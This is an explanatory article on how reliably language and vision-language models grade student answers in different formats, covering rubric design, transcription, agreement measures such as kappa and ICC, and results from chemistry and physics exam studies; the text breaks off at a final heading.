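# How reliably language and vision-language models grade student answers, by answer format

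## What grading an answer involves, for a person and for a model

Automated grading is the use of software to score student work. Older systems mostly handled closed answers, such as a ticked box or a number, which a program can compare with a key. Language models make it feasible to grade open answers too. A language model reads and produces text, so it can score a typed essay, but it can grade handwriting only after the page has been transcribed. A vision-language model also takes in images, so it can score a scanned page directly. AI has also created some of the demand for automated grading. Schaus and Ronval (2026) observe in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* that many institutions have gone back to supervised pen-and-paper exams because generative AI made take-home work hard to trust, which leaves somebody with hundreds of handwritten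 scripts to mark.

A model's grades match a person's more closely for some answer formats than for others. The format can be written text, a number, a formula, a ticked box, a drawing or a graph. Grading consists of several distinct tasks, and which of them are hard depends on the format.

### The steps of grading

A grader finds the answer on the page, reads it and works out what it means. The grader then compares it with the rubric, the marking scheme that defines what earns points. Each separately scored condition is called a criterion. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, awards the points and adds them up.

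People rarely take these steps in strict order. In *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, Suto and Greatorex (2006) had experienced examiners, six in mathematics and six in business studies, think aloud while marking GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England and Wales sit at about 16. Their commentary suggested five strategies. In matching, the examiner compares a word or number in a known place with the mark scheme, which takes little knowledge of the subject. Scanning means searching the whole answer space for one detail. Evaluating means judging whether what the student wrote is true, using the scheme and the examiner's own knowledge. Scrutinising means trying to work out what the student was attempting when an answer is unexpected. In "no response", the examiner looks again at a seemingly empty answer space to confirm that it is empty.

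The study was small and its model tentative, but it shows that the effort of grading depends on the answer as well as the question. For the same question, an examiner may only need to match a correct number to the expected one, but has to go back through the working if the number is wrong.

Any grading steps a model is given come from its prompt. *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), a study of handwritten mathematics worksheets, prompted models to identify the question number, describe the rough work, report the student's exact final answer and then judge it. By contrast, the models in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) received the question, the mark scheme and the answer, and returned only a single whole number. If that number is wrong, the output doesn't show whether the model misread the page or misjudged what it read.

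### Where each format is hard

*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) sorts the questions of one exam at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, into eight formats. The examples below are from that paper.

| Answer format | Example | What is hard for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Tick whether a reaction rate falls, stays the same or rises | Seeing which box the mark belongs to |
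| Short answer | Give the oxidation number of a metal | Reading one or two characters correctly |
| Long answer | Describe the crystal lattice of sodium hydride | Recognising a right idea in unfamiliar words |
| Numerical | Find how many days 20 mg of mercury-203 takes to decay to 1 mg | Following the working when the final number is wrong |
| Symbolic | Write the equilibrium constant for forming bromine chloride | Reading fractions and indices; recognising equivalent forms |
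| Reaction | Write the equation for permanganate oxidising hydrazine | Checking that atoms and charges balance |
| Drawing | Draw a molecule with roughly correct angles | Judging position and connection |
| Graphing | Add an ion's concentration curve to a printed diagram | Separating the student's line from the grid; judging its slope |

Some questions mixed formats, for instance by asking students to draw a molecule and then name it.

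Several mistakes that Cvengros and Kortemeyer describe happened while the model was reading the page, before it had to judge any chemistry. Their grader was o4-mini, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2025. One student had sketched electrons as arrows beside a vertical energy axis. The model mistook the axis for another electron and gave no credit. In other answers, it read a cross as being in the wrong column, matched two correct acidity values to the wrong hydrogen atoms, and overlooked the second half of a formula that continued in another fraction. It also gave full credit for an equation whose charges did not balance, but that mistake probably happened when it compared the answer with the rubric.

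People also make mistakes when reading answers. One student was asked what mercury-203 decays to, which is thallium (Tl), but wrote Ti, the symbol for titanium. A teaching assistant gave full credit, probably because they read the i as an l. The model marked the answer wrong.

### Transcribing first, or judging the image

A model can grade handwriting in two ways. In the first, a program or a person transcribes the page into typed text and formulas, and a language model judges the transcript. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) describes successive attempts to grade one thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich, and the earlier attempts worked this way. In the study published in 2024, the handwriting-recognition tool Mathpix converted the scans into typeset formulas, GPT-4V described the diagrams in words, and GPT-4-32k scored the resulting text. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o transcribed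 each page and GPT-4-Turbo scored the transcripts.

The weakness of grading from a transcript is that the text can leave out part of the answer. One question asked for a diagram of temperature against entropy in an aircraft engine. The meaning of such a diagram depends on which states the lines connect, how the lines bend, and where they run relative to lines of constant pressure. Kortemeyer notes that if the prose description left out a branch, scoring the same transcript again could not recover it. Schaus and Ronval make the same objection for geometric drawings, tables and anything that depends on layout.

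When a student crosses out work, the transcriber has to decide what the student meant to delete. In *HANS* (2026), a dataset of handwritten answer sheets, the transcriptions omit deleted work, and separate files record where the erasures and strikethroughs are. This suits a rubric that ignores deleted work, but mistaking a stray line for a strikethrough can remove a valid step before the grader sees it.

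When transcribing an answer, a vision-language model can also correct the student's mistakes, which removes evidence the grader needs. *DiploMat* (2026), a benchmark built from handwritten arithmetic, documents models writing the correct value where the student had written a wrong one. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested an instruction to copy errors exactly, using typed documents with scrambled words, and found that it helped only partly. Models can also misread an answer, and the grader may then blame the student for the error. To address this, *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) added a second pass in which a detector separates recognition errors from the student's own mistakes, and the model grades again with instructions not to deduct for the recognition errors.

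In the second route, a vision-language model grades the image directly. Someone still has to choose how much of the exam to include in each request. Schaus and Ronval cropped one question at a time, which limits the image to the relevant work but cuts off anything the student continued in the margin or on a scratch page. Cvengros and Kortemeyer sent one page of student work with the matching page of the rubric. For the 2026 version of the thermodynamics exam, Kortemeyer gave GPT-6 Astra the student's complete paper and a 25-page reference document in one request, so that the model could connect a calculation with a result from several pages earlier.

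Skipping the transcript removes one step where information can be lost, but the model can still misread the page. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, found that blurred or rotated photographs sometimes led models to report text that was not there. Occasionally this text resembled the reference solution, so an illegible answer could be marked correct. Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that in rare cases a model made up content for a blank answer space. Their system therefore first checks which questions have an answer, much as Suto and Greatorex's examiners did, and gives unanswered questions zero. It also converts the lecturer's handwritten solution into text, so that the grading model never receives two handwritten solutions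 together.

Direct grading can also leave less to inspect. A teacher can compare a transcript with the page and see where the reading failed. Levine and colleagues kept some of that benefit by asking for transcription and judgement in the same request, which let them attribute each disputed point to the reading or to the rubric.

### A worked example with yes-or-no criteria

Schaus and Ronval's method shows the later steps with unusual clarity. They developed it for a Belgian entrance exam in mathematics, and they illustrate it with a question worth 8 points: find all real solutions of

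sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1.

The student, whose handwritten answer the researchers generated artificially to avoid showing a real candidate's script, starts from the identity sin(4x) = 2 sin(2x) cos(2x). Squaring it and substituting gives

4 sin²(2x) cos²(2x) = 1 − cos⁴(2x).

The right-hand side equals sin²(2x)(1 + cos²(2x)). Moving everything to one side and taking out the common factor leaves

sin²(2x) [3 cos²(2x) − 1] = 0.

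Either factor can be zero. If sin(2x) = 0, then x = kπ/2 for any integer k, and the student gets this right. If the bracket is zero, then cos²(2x) = 1/3, so cos(2x) is either √3/3 or −√3/3. The student writes only the positive root and gets x = ±½ arccos(√3/3) + kπ. The correct answer ends in kπ/2 instead of kπ, which gives twice as many solutions. Between 0° and 180°, the student finds about 27.4° and 152.6° in this second case but misses 62.6° and 117.4°.

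The rubric has five criteria. All of them add points and none subtracts.

| Criterion | Worth | Model's verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: applies the double-angle formula and substitutes | 2 | true | 2 |
| C2: factorises the equation | 2 | true | 2 |
| C3: solves the first case completely | 1.5 | true | 1.5 |
| C4: solves the second case, with both signs | 2 | false | 0 |
| C5: states the solution set and that k is an integer | 0.5 | true | 0.5 |
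| Total | 8 | | 6 |

The model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, must fill in a fixed form. Two fields hold text: a justification for the examiner and feedback for the student. The other five accept only "true" or "false". The form has no field for a score. Ordinary code computes the score afterwards:

S = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ

Here w is what a criterion is worth, and b is 1 if the model marked it true and 0 if false. For this student, S = 2 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 6.

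Using code for the arithmetic prevents some errors that models make. When Kortemeyer's 2024 system asked GPT-4-32k for 22 separate scores at once, the model often left some out or returned values outside the permitted range. On the chemistry exam, o4-mini gave negative totals for a true-or-false question whose rubric set a minimum of zero. Code avoids these mistakes, but it does not check whether the model's verdicts are right. If the model had wrongly accepted C4, the program would still have returned a total of 8.

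A yes-or-no criterion also gives no partial credit. The student found half of the second case's solutions and got nothing for them. An instructor who wanted to reward that half could split C4 into two criteria of one point each. Other systems let the model give partial credit within a criterion. In Kortemeyer's account of the 2025 study, the model rated how fully an answer met each criterion, so that 60% of a two-point criterion earned 1.2 points. The grader in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) likewise returns any score from zero to the criterion's maximum. Partial credit suits incomplete work better, but the grader then has to answer a vaguer question, such as "how well does the student solve the second case?" instead of "does the student give both signs?"

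### Partial credit

The student's 6 out of 8 is partial credit, a score between zero and the maximum. In its mathematics mark schemes, the English exam board AQA (2024) gives method marks for a correct method that could lead to the answer, and accuracy marks for correct results that follow from it. Fox and colleagues give a two-mark example, finding the highest common factor of 84 and 126. Splitting either number into its prime factors earns the method mark, and the answer 42 earns the accuracy mark. A student who factorises correctly but then writes 21 gets one mark.

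Under Pearson's *A level maths marking guidance FAQs* (2024), a student can earn an accuracy mark only after earning the relevant method mark. Schaus and Ronval's model judges each criterion independently, so a rubric writer must write any such condition into the criterion itself.

Partial credit also depends on visible working. The marking principles in *Physics*, from Scotland's exam board, the SQA, include a three-mark calculation with the answer 5.0 Ω. That answer alone earns all three marks, because it implies the right formula and substitution. Without the unit, it earns two. A bare 4.0 Ω earns nothing, since a wrong number implies neither step. A student with a wrong answer can therefore earn marks only from the working, which is usually the messier part of the page.

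An examiner grades an essay by choosing the descriptions of quality that fit it best, which takes more than a glance at the last line. In Fox and colleagues' example, a piece of creative writing is marked out of 24 for content and organisation and out of 16 for technical accuracy.

### Carried-forward errors and alternative solutions

If a student miscalculates a mass in part (a) and then uses it correctly in part (b), the answer to part (b) is wrong although the method is right. This is called a carried-forward error. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* allows marks for the later work if it is correct given the earlier mistake. To apply that rule, the grader has to recalculate part (b) with the student's number instead of relying on the answer key. The teaching assistants on the chemistry exam had instructions to do this.

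A model needs a written rule for how to mark work that follows a mistake. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, told their model not to penalise the same carried-forward error repeatedly, and Kortemeyer's 2026 catalogue of criteria contains rules for consistent work after a mistake. The trigonometry rubric is stricter as worded, because C3 and C4 name particular equations. A student who factorised wrongly and then solved the resulting equations correctly would satisfy neither criterion.

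Students also reach correct answers by methods the mark scheme doesn't list. AQA tells examiners to credit any valid method, and its guidance for another mathematics qualification accepts any equivalent form unless the question demands a specific one. Where the scheme lists several methods, examiners follow the one that gives the student the most marks and may not combine marks from two. Drawings can be equivalent too. Perš and colleagues instruct their model to judge a circuit sketch by its connections, whichever way round the student drew it. Recognising an equivalent answer can require calculation, and Levine and colleagues describe a model that rejected correct rounded decimals because it had converted the exact fractions wrongly.

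Human graders can settle such cases as they go. On the chemistry exam, the instructor and the responsible assistant graded about the first twenty solutions to each question together, then kept a log of unusual solutions so that later students with the same idea got the same points. Schaus and Ronval's model grades each answer in isolation. This prevents one student's work from affecting another's grade, but the rubric covers an unforeseen method only if a person adds it. Schaus and Ronval tested their wording on at most five scripts per question before grading the rest.

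## How agreement is measured, and why formats are hard to compare

Researchers measure how well a model grades by comparing its scores with reference grades, which are the scores people gave the same answers and may themselves be wrong. There are many ways to summarise the comparison. The most common in research on essays is quadratic weighted kappa, followed by two kinds of correlation, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). The choice matters because two measures can rank the same answer formats in opposite orders.

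### Measures based on the raw scores

Suppose a person and a model both grade N answers. The person's score for an answer is h, the model's score is m, and their averages are h̄ and m̄.

Exact agreement = (number of answers where m = h) / N

Mean absolute difference = sum of |m − h| / N

Signed bias = sum of (m − h) / N

Pearson correlation r = sum of (m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √[sum of (m − m̄)² × sum of (h − h̄)²]

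Exact agreement doesn't measure the size of errors, so a miss by a quarter of a point counts the same as a miss by five points. Adjacent agreement is looser and counts any score within one point of the human grader's as a match. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) reports both for essays. On a two-mark question, though, almost any score would count as adjacent agreement.

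The mean absolute difference measures the size of the errors but not their direction. Signed bias measures the direction, with a positive value meaning that the model over-awards on average. But generous and harsh errors offset each other, so an inaccurate grader can have a bias of zero. Pearson's r measures how closely the model's scores rise and fall with the person's. It doesn't detect a constant shift, so r stays the same if the model adds two points to every answer.

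### Correcting for chance

Kappa compares exact agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the exact agreement. The chance level, pₑ, is how often the two graders would agree if each grader's scores were shuffled at random among the answers.

The same percent agreement can give very different values of kappa. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right and the grader passes all 100. The grader agrees with the key on 90%, but chance agreement is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. This is because the grader's marks don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose 50 are right, and the grader fails 5 of those and passes 5 of the wrong ones. Agreement is again 90%, but chance agreement is only 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8.

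Kappa can also mislead, because a low value can come from the mix of right and wrong answers. If the second grader, who errs on one answer in ten of each kind, marks the first set of answers, that grader passes 81 of the 90 right answers and 1 of the 10 wrong ones. Agreement is still 90%, but kappa drops to 0.59, although the grader is just as good at telling right from wrong.

With more than two score levels, plain kappa also treats a near miss like a complete one. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each error by the square of its size. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) gives the formula:

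QWK = 1 − (sum of Oᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ) / (sum of Eᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ), with Wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

O is the observed number of answers that got score i from one grader and j from the other, E is the number expected by chance, and k is the number of score levels.

Lin's concordance correlation starts from Pearson's r and lowers it for any difference in average or spread. With sₘ and sₕ as the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, it is

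CCC = 2 r sₘ sₕ / [sₘ² + sₕ² + (m̄ − h̄)²]

The two formulas give the same number when scores are evenly spaced and variances are calculated by dividing by N. The numerator in QWK is proportional to the average squared gap between the graders' scores. The denominator is proportional to the average squared gap when those scores are paired at random, which equals sₘ² + sₕ² + (m̄ − h̄)². The factor (k − 1)² appears in both and cancels.

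The next table shows these measures for three invented graders. Each scores five answers that a person gave 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5.

| Measure | Generous grader: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Erratic grader: 1, 0, 3, 2, 4 | One blunder: 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Signed bias | +1.0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Pearson r | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
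| Kappa | −0.19 | 0 | 0.75 |
| QWK and Lin's concordance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The third grader ranks best by plain kappa but worst by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). QWK also can't distinguish the first two graders, although an instructor could correct the generous one's scores by subtracting a point and couldn't correct the erratic one's.

A QWK above 0.70 commonly counts as acceptable. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of essay scoring, cautions that QWK is sensitive to how scores are distributed and how the scale is defined. Both vary between formats, so a QWK of 0.70 on ticked boxes doesn't mean the grading is as good as it is at 0.70 on essays.

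### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation can handle more than two graders. In the form that most of these studies use, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(graders) + V(residual)]

V(graders) is how much graders differ in overall strictness, and V(residual) is the remaining variation, such as that caused by one grader's dislike of a particular method. For the average of several graders, both terms are divided by the number of graders, which always makes the result look better. A reader therefore needs to know whether a figure describes one grader or an average.

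The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. If the students in a group are all about equally good, V(answers) is small and the ICC is low even when the graders differ by only a point or two. Some studies use the ICC to compare repeated runs of one model. Schaus and Ronval, for example, report 0.99 for a single run. That figure measures the model's consistency with itself, so a model that misreads the same symbol every time would still score well.

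### Macro-averaged F1 and its chance level

Cvengros and Kortemeyer ranked the formats on their chemistry exam by macro-averaged F1, which treats every possible score, such as 0.25 or 0.5 points, as a separate category. For each score, true positives (TP) are the answers that both the model and the person gave that score, false positives (FP) are those that only the model gave it, and false negatives (FN) are those that only the person gave it.

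F1 for one score level = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the plain average over all n levels. A score that three students received weighs as much as a score that 300 received, and near misses earn nothing. Because agreement gets harder as levels multiply, Cvengros and Kortemeyer adjusted the result for chance:

normed F1 = (F1 − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

They interpret 0 as random guessing and negative values as worse than guessing. This assumes that random guessing gives a macro-F1 of 1/n, which needs checking because some scores are much more common than others on most questions.

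Suppose the person gives a certain score to a share p of the answers, and a grader who never looks at the answers gives it to a share q. In a large sample, F1 for that score is 2pq / (p + q). If the guesser uses each score as often as the person does, then q = p and F1 equals p. The shares add up to 1 across the n possible scores, so the average F1 is 1/n, however unequal the shares are.

Every other guesser does worse, because 2pq / (p + q) is never larger than (p + q) / 2. A grader who gives every answer the same score gets an F1 of 2p / [n(1 + p)], where p is the share of answers that deserved that score. With five levels and p = 0.3, the F1 is 0.092 and the normed F1 is −0.13. So 1/n is the most an uninformed grader can expect, and a negative normed F1 can simply mean the grades carry no information. In the earlier example, the grader who passed all 100 answers has a kappa of 0 but a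 normed F1 of −0.05.

In Cvengros and Kortemeyer's chemistry study (2025), o4-mini probably came close to giving every graph the same score. In one analysis, which left out the most surprising grades, exact agreement on graphs was 0.30, macro-F1 was 0.094 and normed F1 was −0.13. A grader who gave every graph the same score would produce almost exactly these figures. Cvengros and Kortemeyer describe the grading as worse than random, but it was probably useless rather than systematically wrong.

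### How the choice of measure reorders formats

Exact agreement depends heavily on the number of score levels. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, analysed marking data from four exam boards for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. The boards mix answers whose marks senior examiners have already set into other examiners' work without telling them. As the maximum mark rose, exact agreement with the preset mark fell steeply, while the spread of the differences stayed roughly constant as a percentage of the maximum. Examiners therefore looked much worse on high-mark questions when judged by exact agreement, even though they were about as precise relative to the maximum mark as on low-mark questions.

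The same reversal appears when a model does the grading. When Pathak and colleagues graded physics exams with GPT-5.5 in 2026, the experimental papers had the lowest exact agreement of any group of papers, at 56%. But the 416 question parts in those papers, which involve data tables and plotted graphs, had the smallest mean absolute difference (as a percentage of the maximum mark) and the highest correlation of any question type.

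The share of full-credit answers can also make percent agreement and kappa rank two formats in opposite orders. If 95 of 100 ticked boxes are correct and the model marks all 100 correct, it has 95% agreement and a kappa of 0. If 50 of 100 drawings are correct and the model wrongly rejects five and wrongly accepts five, it has 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.8.

Something similar happened to the long answers on the chemistry exam. They ranked first of the eight single formats by normed F1. When Cvengros and Kortemeyer kept only answers that the model had given at least half credit, exact agreement on long answers rose from 80% to 82%, but normed F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.25 and the format dropped to sixth. The filter had removed all of the model's low scores, but any low score the human grader had given a remaining answer still counted as a level, with an F1 of zero, and pulled the average down.

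Pooling questions with different maximum marks can also inflate the correlation between the model's scores and a person's. For example, students might get 0 or 1 equally often on a one-mark question, and 8 or 10 equally often on a ten-mark question. A model that knows these possible scores but chooses between them by tossing a coin has zero correlation with the person within each question. Pooling equal numbers of answers to the two questions raises r to 0.97, because both graders give higher scores on the ten-mark question. Converting the scores to percentages of the maximum only partly fixes this, lowering r to 0.24. Pathak and colleagues' correlations by question type also pool parts with different maxima, so some of the differences between types may come from the mix of parts.

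Pooling affects F1 as well. Half a point can be full credit on one part and a quarter of the credit on another, but both count as the same category. The nine multiple-choice parts of the chemistry exam together had 20 different score values, while the only long-answer question had five. Drawing and graphing also had one question each when not combined with other formats, so it's impossible to separate the effect of the format from that of the particular question.

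### Why totals agree better than single answers

Agreement on a whole exam is usually better than on its questions. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a total, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between students, from the reliability R of a single question:

reliability of k similar questions = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

If one question has a reliability of 0.5, the total score on ten like it has a reliability of 5 / 5.5 = 0.91. A strong student tends to gain on every question, so over k questions the variance due to real differences between students grows with k². Independent grading errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only with k. Cvengros and Kortemeyer use this argument to explain why the model's scores accounted for 61% to 85% of the variation on individual problems but 91% on the total.

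The argument depends on errors being independent. Rhead and colleagues assume the same when they add up marking errors across an exam paper, because different examiners usually mark different questions. They note that this assumption may fail if one person marks the whole script. It may also fail when one model grades the entire exam.

Repeated runs can partly check whether grading errors cancel when part scores are added up. When Cvengros and Kortemeyer ran o4-mini five times, scores typically varied between runs by 0.25 points on a single part and 1.92 points on the total of 46 parts. The total would vary by 0.25 × √46, or about 1.7 points, if the errors were independent, and by 11.5 points if they all went in the same direction. The random errors therefore mostly canceled. This comparison can't detect mistakes that the model repeats in every run.

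A bias shared by all answers doesn't cancel in the total. If a model over-awards by 0.05 points on each of 46 parts, the total is 2.3 points too high. If every student gains equally, r doesn't change and the instructor can subtract the excess. A bias that depends on the student is harder to correct. If a model under-awards by 0.1 points per part when the handwriting is faint, a student who writes faintly throughout loses 4.6 points, and subtracting the class's average error would leave most of that loss.

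Totals also hide formats that the model grades poorly. Only one of the chemistry exam's 46 parts was pure graphing, so the model could grade that part completely wrong and still produce a good total.

### How well people agree with each other

A model shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with a human examiner if two human examiners wouldn't agree perfectly with each other. Schaus and Ronval cite a 1913 study by Starch and Elliott as an early demonstration that independent examiners give very different marks to the same mathematics script. *On the Reliability of Examination Markings* (1922), a letter in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, mentions, without naming the study, a mathematics paper that teachers had marked anywhere from 28 to 92. Those teachers had no agreed standard. Modern examiners have mark schemes and training and agree much more closely, though how closely depends on the subject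 and the kind of answer.

In Rhead and colleagues' data for 2015, examiners gave the preset mark to about 95% of physics answers. For English, the figure per question was about 50%, according to Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*. Rhead and colleagues' later update, based on the 2017 exams, estimated that the chance of a student receiving the grade the preset marks would have produced ranged from 96% for one mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. These probabilities also depend on how close the grade boundaries are, and Rhead and colleagues point out in the update that some answers have more than one legitimate mark.

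Raikes and Massey (2007), in *Item-level examiner agreement*, sorted questions from five exams by how much judgement the mark scheme left to the examiner. The average ICC was 0.973 for questions with a single accepted answer, 0.820 for those with a list of creditable points, and 0.773 for those where examiners chose the best-fitting description of quality. Agreement also varied by subject, with points-based questions averaging 0.856 in chemistry but 0.608 in economics. Six sociology essay questions, each worth 25 marks, averaged 0.825.

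*Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2009) comes closest to comparing answer formats for human markers. It covers 1,012 questions from 38 public exams. On one-mark questions, the median exact agreement between an examiner and a team leader was about 99%. Among questions worth the same number of marks, agreement was about six percentage points higher for diagrams, sketches, formulas, equations and ticks than for answers of two or more sentences. The agreement levels are probably somewhat too high because the team leaders could see the first examiner's marks, which *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement* links to inflated agreement. Still, people evidently don't find drawings and formulas especially hard to mark consistently, so if a model does worse on drawings than on explanations, ordinary human disagreement is unlikely to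 be the reason.

Human graders also find partial credit difficult. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) asked four experienced instructors to grade handwritten answers to a three-part problem about a stone thrown from a roof. The instructors graded the first ten answers with a holistic rubric, scoring each of six skills from 0 to 3 across the whole answer. Agreement (ICC) was 0.88 overall but only 0.28 for mid-level answers. On single skills, it ranged from 0.93 for recognising constant acceleration to 0.41 for mathematical procedures. The instructors then graded ten other answers with a checklist that tied points to specific steps. The ICC was 0.94 overall and 0.89 for mid-level answers.

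The 0.28 is a weaker finding than it looks. It rests on three answers, apparently those with average totals of 11.5, 13.5 and 14.25 out of 18, since the published scores for those three reproduce it. Totals this similar leave little real variation between answers for an ICC to measure. The standard deviation of the four instructors' scores averaged about 2.1 points on these answers and 1.5 on the other seven, a much smaller difference than the ICCs of 0.28 and 0.92 suggest. The 0.28 is also the reliability of a single instructor's score, although Tang and colleagues present their ICCs as the reliability of an average. The same scores give 0.61 for the average of all four instructors. The checklist round used different answers, so its 0.89 can't be credited to the checklist alone, although explicit steps plausibly helped.

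Tang and colleagues added GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a fifth grader. With the holistic rubric, the ICC for mid-level answers rose only from 0.28 to 0.30, but four of the five graders were human, so the combined figure is weak evidence about the model. With the checklist and one full-credit answer in the prompt as an example, the overall ICC stayed between 0.78 and 0.92, but the ICC for mid-level answers fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The model gave between 3 and 6 points out of 20 to one student whom the instructors had given 14.5 on average.

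Neither the chemistry exam nor Pathak and colleagues' physics exams had a second, independent set of human grades. It is therefore unknown how often a second person would also have disagreed with the reference grade where the model did.

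## Real exams graded by both people and models

The main studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar correlations between the model's exam totals and the official ones: about 0.95 on the chemistry exam at ETH Zurich, 0.93 to 0.96 on a set of Indian physics exams, and 0.92 to 0.97 on a Belgian entrance exam. But results by answer format differed between the chemistry and physics studies. The model graded a written explanation best and a graph worst on the chemistry exam, while on the physics exams it graded data and graphs best and conceptual writing worst.

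### The chemistry exam at ETH Zurich

The exam was the final in a general chemistry course for students of biology, pharmacy and health sciences. It had 46 parts worth 60 points. Of the 459 students, 296 agreed to take part in the study, which gave Cvengros and Kortemeyer 13,616 answers to compare. The model o4-mini graded the answers using the course's own rubric, which divided the points finely. For example, a correct entry in one table earned 0.25 points, and a correct sketch earned one point. Teaching assistants provided the reference grades, with one assistant grading all the students' answers to a given part. For a format with only one part, the figures therefore compare the model with one person.

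| Format | Parts | Answers | Exact agreement | Normed F1 (0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1 | 296 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Short answer | 6 | 1,776 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Reaction | 3 | 888 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | 2,664 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Numerical | 18 | 5,328 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 888 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Drawing | 1 | 296 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Combined formats | 4 | 1,184 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
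| Graphing | 1 | 296 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| All parts | 46 | 13,616 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

Long answers rank highest on both measures and graphing ranks lowest, but long answers, drawing and graphing had only one part each. For the long answer, students described a crystal lattice in two or three sentences, and o4-mini gave at least half credit to 230 of the 296 students. On the graphing question, it gave at least half credit to only 25. With 296 answers, the 80% agreement on the lattice question is accurate to within about five percentage points for that question, but it doesn't show how well the model would grade other explanations.

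Agreement on multiple choice may have been only 69% because at least some of these parts needed several ticks, such as one in each of four rows. If a model grades each row correctly 91% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four rows right only 69% of the time. Parts that combined formats, such as drawing a molecule and then naming it, also required the model to grade more than one thing correctly, which may be why agreement on them was even lower than on the drawing alone.

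o4-mini gave too few points on 24% of answers and too many on 14%. Many of its obvious errors involved graphics, such as counting an energy axis as an electron. It also missed a fraction in an equilibrium expression, possibly because the fraction line was badly aligned, and it placed a tick in the wrong column. That tick was not a clean cross. Cvengros and Kortemeyer consider the printed grid behind the graphs a distraction because the model processes background and foreground lines alike.

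### The Indian physics exams

Pathak and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade 520 handwritten submissions totaling 10,364 pages. Of the submissions, 350 came from a national Physics Olympiad theory exam and 40 from a university quantum mechanics exam. The other 130 came from the camp where India chooses its Olympiad team, at which 26 candidates each took two theory exams and three experimental ones.

The model used the same official rubrics as the examiners, which covered partial credit, common errors, alternative methods and carried-forward errors. One examiner graded each question and a second checked the mark before release. The model graded everything twice. Between the two rounds, Pathak and colleagues studied the disagreements and revised the model's instructions. The figures below are from the second round, so they may somewhat overstate how well the model grades.

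| Question type | Answers | Mean absolute difference (% of maximum) | Bias (% of maximum) | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and graphs | 416 | 6.6 | +4.4 | 0.96 |
| Numerical | 1,978 | 7.6 | +0.7 | 0.88 |
| Diagrams | 1,082 | 7.7 | +2.5 | 0.89 |
| Derivations | 2,876 | 9.1 | +2.3 | 0.91 |
| Conceptual writing | 706 | 10.7 | +4.3 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 gave too many marks on every type of question, whereas o4-mini had given too few overall. Conceptual writing was also the worst type in the first round, at 16.6%, and data and graphs was the best, at 9.3%, so the revised instructions did not cause the difference between them.

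One question may account for much of the poor result for conceptual writing. The national exam included an eight-mark thermodynamics question on which students had to justify their verdict on each of several options. It probably supplied 350 of the 706 conceptual answers, since a second question from that exam would leave only six answers for the other exams, which had 26 and 40 students. In the first round, the model's marks for 72 of the answers to this question differed from the official ones by an average of 38% of the maximum. A single question in each subject may therefore largely explain why long answers came first in chemistry and conceptual writing came last in physics.

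The recurring disagreements in physics were mostly about judgement. GPT-5.5 sometimes gave credit for plausible symbols, tables or diagram features in answers that examiners had given no marks. It also gave too much credit for correct-looking results that followed faulty reasoning. In experimental work, it often recognised plotted points, fitted lines and slopes, but did less well when the mark depended on whether the data, fit, uncertainty and conclusion supported one another. It also missed some visual details, such as curves that bent the wrong way on a thermodynamic diagram, which it accepted until the instructions described the shape.

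It sometimes read student work impressively well, finding sketches that a student had drawn on later pages, outside the answer box. It also gave full credit to a student who had derived an energy correctly but made a factor-of-two error when copying it into the summary box. o4-mini, which saw one page at a time, could not have connected work on separate pages. The examples in both studies were hand-picked, so they don't show how common each kind of mistake was.

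### Partial credit and team selection

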